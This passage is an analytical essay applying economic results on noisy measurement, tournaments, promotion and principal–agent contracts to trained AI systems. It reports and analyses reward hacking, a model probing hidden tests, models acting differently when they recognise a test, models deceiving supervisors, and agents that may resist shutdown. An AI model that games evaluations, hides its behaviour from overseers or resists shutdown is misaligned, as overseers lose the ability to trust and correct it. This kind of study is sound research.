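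A noisier test solves this problem. If unqualified applicants get a high score half the time by luck, and qualified ones always do, the evaluator can accept everyone with a high score. Accuracy is again 75%, and the evaluator lacks the information that would give it a reason to change the rule. Noise can also make decisions fairer. In another of the paper's examples, two groups are equally qualified but one finds cramming harder than the other, and the most accurate single cutoff makes more mistakes about the smaller group. With enough noise nobody crams, so accuracy is the same for both groups.

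Randomness isn't always necessary. A fixed rule may be fully accurate if the evaluator can raise the pass mark until cramming takes more effort than acceptance is worth to unqualified applicants, although some qualified applicants then have to cram to pass. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) shows that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one and is sometimes more accurate.

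Repeated testing can undo the benefit of adding noise. If applicants can take the noisy test twice and submit their better score, 75% of unqualified applicants pass and accuracy falls to 62.5%. If the evaluator instead requires a high score on both tests, only 25% of unqualified applicants would pass without cramming. But if cramming once is enough for both tests, it raises an unqualified applicant's chance of passing by 75 percentage points, which is enough to make cramming worthwhile. All the unqualified applicants then cram, and accuracy falls back to 50%.

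## Which results about human workers hold for trained AI systems?

In Braverman and Garg's model, applicants decide whether to cram, and noise changes what they gain by cramming. In most results about workers and contestants, a person similarly weighs the downsides of an action against its likely reward, and noise changes that reward. The winner's curse, by contrast, requires no assumption about motives. A result about effort or risk-taking applies to a trained AI system only if something in training or selection can take the place of the motive.

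### Pay, training and selection

Pay changes what a person chooses to do, so an employee who loses a bonus for speed can slow down the next day. Training changes the system itself, and the resulting behavior remains after the rewards stop. Selection only eliminates versions, so a developer who keeps the fastest of twenty gets a fast system without making any of them faster.

| Assumption | Human case | Trained AI system | Consequence |
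|---|---|---|---|
| Effort is costly | Workers add effort until its cost outweighs the likely reward | The operator pays for computation, and the system bears no cost unless the training reward includes one | Noise lowers lasting effort only if something in training pulls against it |
| Workers value pay | A larger prize can make up for noisier measurement | Rewards act through changes to the parameters | Doubling every reward does nothing in GRPO, which rescales rewards anyway |
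| Workers dislike risk | They want higher average pay when luck matters more | Training usually aims at the highest average reward, whatever its spread | Noisy scores are no reason to offer weaker rewards |
| Workers can leave | The employer must match what other jobs offer | The system can't refuse a test or a training run, but its provider can refuse a contract | Limits on acceptable pay apply to the provider |
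| Workers remember past results | They learn their ability and adjust | The system sees past results only if someone retrains it or includes them in its text | Results about learning and feedback need a record that someone supplies |

Noise has a more lasting effect on workers than on AI systems. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament model, doubling the noise halves effort for as long as the noise lasts, because workers dislike effort and so always have a reason to do less. In the simplest model by Rad and colleagues, grading errors slow the AI system's progress towards correct answers, but nothing in the model pushes it away from them, so it still reaches the same accuracy, but later.

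### When computation plays the part of effort

Developers can add penalties to training that counteract the incentive to score higher. One is the KL penalty, which causes grading errors to lower final accuracy as well as slow progress. Another is a penalty on computation, which keeps answers short.

Suppose a model that reasons for *n* thousand words finds the correct answer with probability 1 − e^(−*n*). The reward is 1 for a pass, minus 0.1 for each thousand words. Extra reasoning raises the chance of passing by only J times as much as it raises the chance of being right, so the average reward is highest when

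J × e^(−*n*) = 0.1.

At the length with the highest average reward, accuracy is 1 − 0.1/J, which is 90% with a perfect grader, 86% with a J of 0.7 and 67% with a J of 0.3. The model reasons for about 2,300 words with the perfect grader and 1,100 with a J of 0.3. Longer training wouldn't close this gap, because shorter answers earn more on average under the noisier grader. If training finds the length with the highest average reward, the system does less when the measure is noisier, as workers do in Lazear and Rosen's model.

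The effect here depends on the form of the noise. If the grader added zero-mean random noise to every score, the average reward for each length would stay the same, so the best length would too. In a tournament, the same noise lowers effort because rewards depend only on rank.

### Results that depend only on selection

The shrinkage formula, the winner's curse, and Ryvkin and Ortmann's figures on how often the best player wins apply unchanged to AI systems, because they assume only that a score is a true score plus error. Lazear and Rosen's finding about larger prize spreads and Ederer's finding about discouraged workers have no direct counterpart in AI systems, because both require a worker who wants the prize and finds the work a burden.

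Risk-taking can also appear in trained AI systems, but for a different reason. A person who is behind may gamble to reach first place. In experiments by Goschin and colleagues, programs that copied only the top scorers came to favour high-variance candidates, although no candidate chose to take a risk.

*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) combines choice and selection in one simulation. People compete on a proxy, such as publication counts for scientists, that only partly reflects what society wants. In each round they choose their effort, and then the program replaces some of the losers with slightly altered copies of winners. The proxy's information about the goal is the cosine of the angle between the two. At 60 degrees, work aimed purely at the proxy contributes half as much to the goal as it does to the proxy, and beyond 90 degrees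 it harms the goal.

In the main version, people mostly inherit their working practices rather than choose them, so practices can drift towards the proxy through selection alone. The drift settles at a level that depends on how informative the proxy is and how much people want to do their job well for its own sake. Only the copying and replacement carry over directly to the case where a developer keeps the top-scoring versions of a model. Whether the versions have anything like a wish to do the job well depends on how the developer trained them.

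### Allowing for luck in promotion

The Peter Principle is the saying that organisations promote people to their level of incompetence. *The Peter Principle* (Lazear, 2003) argues that employees would do worse on average after promotion even if firms made the best possible decisions, because the luck that helps people meet the standard for promotion doesn't last.

In the model, performance in each period is lasting ability plus fresh luck. Ability and luck follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Everyone starts in an easy job, where output is 1 + 0.5 × performance. In the difficult job, output equals performance, so the difficult job suits anyone whose expected performance is above 2. The table compares a firm that promotes everyone who performs above 2 with one that requires performance above 4.

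| Standard | Share who meet it | Their average performance before promotion | After promotion | Their average output if they had stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 4.42 | 2.21 | 2.10 |

With a standard of 2, the firm would do better on average to leave these employees where they were. The best standard is 4, because with a reliability ratio of 0.5, a performance of 4 shrinks to an expected 2. Even with this standard, performance halves after promotion, so a decline doesn't show that the firm chose badly. If the standard deviation of luck falls to 0.1, the best standard drops to 2.02. (Lazear's figures for these two standards are 4.01 and 2.08.) If most employees suited the difficult job, luck would instead lower the best standard below 2.

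A firm can also wait for better evidence, but then able people spend longer in the wrong job. Lazear compares promoting people after the first of three periods with waiting until after the second, when the firm knows each person's ability exactly. Over the three periods, average output is 3.004 if the firm waits and 3.000 if it decides early. The difference is small because so few people suit the difficult job. If luck plays no part, deciding early is always better.

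A developer deciding whether to replace a working model with a new one has the same problem. Hu and Tang's threshold for accepting a change is Lazear's promotion standard with a break-even point of zero. But the developer hardly needs a probation period, because they can run 16 copies of the new model at the same time on separate sets of tasks. This cuts the variance of luck to a sixteenth, which would lower the best standard in Lazear's example from 4 to about 2.1.

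Lazear also considers another cause of decline: part of an employee's performance may come from a talent for the old job that is useless in the new one. Performance could then fall after promotion even if the firm measured it exactly. Similarly, a model chosen for its coding benchmark score may do worse on a customer's software. Repeating the benchmark wouldn't help, because it would only measure the model's talent for the benchmark more precisely.

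Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. Suppose a firm hires 100 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw that the interviews missed. The firm should expect about one flawed employee, and it is almost impossible for all 100 to be flawed. If the firm instead runs 100 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of such a flaw, the expected number of flawed copies is still one, but there is a 1% chance that every copy has the flaw and a 99% chance that none does.

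### Qualities the score leaves out

Principal–agent theory studies how someone who delegates work, the principal, can get good results from an agent whose actions the principal can't fully observe. In the standard version with one task, noise limits how strongly pay should depend on results. If each unit of output is worth 1, effort *e* costs *ke*²/2 and the worker's dislike of risk has strength *r*, the best share of output to pay the worker is

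1/(1 + *rk*σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With *rk* at 0.01, the share is 50% when σ is 10 and 20% when σ is 20. If the worker doesn't mind risk, *r* is zero and the share is 100% however noisy the measure. A system trained to maximise its average reward resembles that worker, so this reason for weak incentives disappears.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives another reason why firms may pay fixed wages, one that applies even when they have good measures of output. Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two equally tiring tasks, and the employer can measure output in only one. On a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to refuse a request to split the time evenly. Even a tiny bonus for the measured task makes an hour on it worth more, so a worker who cares only about pay and tiredness spends all ten hours there. An employer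 who needs both tasks done may therefore do better to offer no bonus, even if the measure has no error.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this idea to AI systems. Their main result uses four assumptions:

- the quality of the work has several dimensions,
- the evaluation covers only some of them,
- the system's behaviour responds to the evaluation,
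- the system's resources are limited.

In the model, the system acts as if it divided its resources to maximise a weighted sum of qualities. Let λ be the degree to which the score drives behaviour. The weight on a measured quality is λ times its weight in the score plus (1 − λ) times its value to the principal. The weight on an unmeasured quality is only (1 − λ) times its value to the principal. Wang and Huang prove that if every quality gets some resources, the system gives too few to every unmeasured quality, and the principal is worse off as a result.

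For example, suppose a user values correct code and readable code equally, the score measures only correctness and gives it the same weight as the user does, and each quality equals the square root of the resources spent on it. Splitting resources evenly is best for the user. If λ is 0.5, the system spends 80% on correctness and 20% on readability, and the total value is 5% lower than with an even split. If λ is 0.9, it spends 99% on correctness and 1% on readability, and the total value is 23% lower. These losses don't depend on noise, so running the same evaluation more times wouldn't change them.

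Wang and Huang also propose an index that divides each quality's weight in the system's behaviour by its value to the principal. Only relative weights matter when resources are fixed, so they are wrong to claim that a measured quality gets too few resources whenever its index is below 1. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 in the score and λ is 0.5, its index is 0.9, but the system still spends 76% of its resources on correctness because the index for readability is only 0.5.

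Wang and Huang analyze systems that use many tools. They assume that each tool adds one quality to check, and that each pair in a fixed share of the pairs of tools adds another. If that share is a fifth, 10 tools bring 19 qualities and 100 tools bring 1,090. An evaluator who makes one check per tool covers 53% of the qualities with 10 tools and 9% with 100. Their theorem is that coverage tends to zero unless the resources for evaluation grow as fast as the square of the number of tools. Coverage counts all qualities equally, however, so the loss may be small if the checks include the important ones.

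They reject the objection that one overall score could cover every interaction, arguing that a single number controls only one dimension. But in their own model, a single score that weights every quality by its value to the principal would cause no distortion. The score has to respond to each quality, and a test of whether the finished program works can respond to many at once.

The abstract overstates the theorem by presenting it as proof that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", since a system can neglect readability without fooling a grader. Wang and Huang only conjecture that, above some level of capability, systems will put resources into making their work harder to evaluate, and that more capable systems may then serve the principal worse. The conjectures need further assumptions, and the proof is incomplete. The paper includes no experiments, though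 it suggests testing whether the same model neglects unmeasured qualities more when it has more tools.

### The dispute over paying AI systems

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that economists' remedies for such problems suit systems in which one model assigns work to others. The supervising model can't see everything the others have read or how they reached their answers. The paper also argues that models can have goals of their own, citing simulated experiments in which models behaved in misaligned ways after learning they faced replacement.

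In their illustration, a gold miner's hard work raises the chance of a find from one in three to two in three. The employer earns 2,000 from a find and 500 from a failure. A bonus of 100 for a find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit from 1,000 to 1,433. The bonus must be at least the cost of the effort divided by the increase in the chance of a find. If luck mattered more and effort added only one chance in six, the employer would have to double the bonus. A developer cannot apply this calculation to a model that bears no cost of effort and has no use for a bonus.

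In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) propose treating AI agents as if they maximised payment minus cost, and paying for results instead of computation. They acknowledge that this partly conflates the agents with the companies that provide them, and that AI agents' responses to incentives are less clear than people's. In one of their examples, Claude Code performed worse on complex tasks after its provider let the model decide how long to think and set the default effort to a middle level. The provider made these changes, so the example is evidence about a provider's incentives.

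Paying for results makes more sense when the money goes to a company. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a contract that gives a provider a reason to use its best model when the customer can't see which model answered. It pays 3 cents for a long answer without checking it, and 47 cents for a short one if an inspection finds it good. On existing benchmark data, the customer gained 14% more than under the best contract based on length alone. But the calculation assumes that each model's chance of writing a long answer is fixed. A provider that could pad a cheap model's answers would collect the 3 cents without using the better model.

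Random grading errors are a small problem for such a company. If it earns $1 for each passing answer and half of its answers pass, its pay per task has a standard deviation of 50 cents, but its average pay over 10,000 independent tasks has a standard error of half a cent. It therefore needs little compensation for risk. A grader that regularly rejects one kind of good answer is a larger problem, because the company loses that income in every batch.

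Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also uses principal–agent theory to identify problems such as hidden information, but argues that pay-based remedies don't carry over. Profit shares and penalties work through self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Developers might be able to build it in, but an agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. That is the problem the remedies are meant to solve. Kolt adds that failures often come from a lack of competence, which more motivation wouldn't fix, as when a customer-service agent gives the wrong answer about an unfamiliar policy.

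The point about competence doesn't cover every case. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol submitting programs designed to reveal hidden tests, which lack of skill doesn't explain. The remedy there is to change the training or the tests, since a bonus would give the model no new reason to be honest. The warning about self-interest is harder to answer. Even Su (2026), who supports incentives and proposes giving long-running AI agents budgets, permissions and performance reviews in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, warns that an agent with a stake in continuing to operate may learn to protect itself from being shut down.

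### Do promised rewards improve a model's work?

In an experiment by Su, promising language models a reward in the prompt did not improve their results on 60 office tasks with answers that a program could check. The models gave 52 correct answers when the prompt said that their bonus and continued employment depended on success, and 54 when the prompt was neutral. Only the 15 scheduling tasks left room for improvement, because the models solved every task of the other three types. With one run per task, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect.

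Success rose to 100% when Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with more room to reason, and allowed one retry on any task that failed a check. Su presents this as evidence that allocating resources improves performance where words don't. The result shows that more capable systems do better, but not that a system responded to an incentive. The price-weighted cost was also 4.8 times as high. Su also simulated the full scheme and found large benefits, but they came mainly from matching models to tasks and from granting permissions. Changing the size of the bonus made no detectable difference, even though the simulated agents were designed to respond to incentives.

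Offering models outcomes they prefer, rather than money, did not reliably improve their work in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). The study first estimated which outcomes each of seven models preferred, then offered outcomes the model ranked high or low in return for good work. The offer made a significant difference in one of 28 comparisons, and chance would produce about 1.4 at the 5% level. When the researchers sorted the pairs into tenths by how strongly the model preferred one outcome, work done for the preferred outcome won between 46.9% and 57.3% of comparisons in each tenth. The win rate was highest for the strongest preferences, but it did not rise steadily with preference strength. Letting the models reason at length before writing an essay didn't change the result.

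*Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that promising a model money raised its accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others, with no clear pattern. The paper concludes that models always make the greatest effort their architecture allows. This conclusion is too strong if effort means computation, because prompts can change how much a model writes, and therefore how much it computes. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), promising money to Mistral 7B, a small model, shortened its answers by about 3% and slightly lowered their quality. Threatening to take money away lengthened them by 4% without a detectable change in quality. The promise also raised the motivation the model reported before the task, so such reports are a poor guide to performance.

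These experiments support Kolt on stated pay. They don't test rewards during training, which change behaviour whether or not the model values anything.

### When behaviour changes under test

Lazear also considers whether people do worse after promotion because they stop trying as hard once the contest is over. If so, those who were turned down should also do worse, whereas they should improve on average if the cause is luck, as in Lazear's statistical explanation. The statistical explanation holds under any system of pay, while the decline in effort requires one that rewards the promotion itself.

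A deployed model has no promotion to work towards, but it may behave differently if it can recognise a test. Suppose a model follows a safety rule 98% of the time when it recognises a test and 80% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half of its tests, it scores 89% but follows the rule only 80% of the time in ordinary use. A second model that follows the rule 85% of the time in both settings would be safer but score lower. The first model's 9-point gap is systematic error, so adding similar tests wouldn't reduce it.

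Developers can use Lazear's comparison to look for signs that models recognised a test. They can check both the chosen and the rejected models on records of ordinary use that are as difficult as the test. If only luck separated the models, the average for the whole group should stay about the same. If the average falls, the models may have recognised the test, or all of them may have practised on its tasks. New test questions are less useful here because a model may recognise those as tests too.

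The same problem affects Wang and Huang's λ, which they propose to estimate by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. If a model detected that the supposedly unevaluated tasks were a test, it would behave the same way in both conditions, and the estimate of λ would be too low.

Some evidence suggests that models can adapt to an overseer. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which language models disclosed information selectively or deceived the people supervising them. Su cites research in which models trained on human preferences responded to signs of evaluation with flattery. In Su's own experiment, however, the models' claims of success almost always matched the checked results. Those tasks were short and the answers easy to check, so the models had little to gain from a false claim. None of these findings measures how often models recognise an ordinary benchmark, or how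 much recognising it changes their scores.
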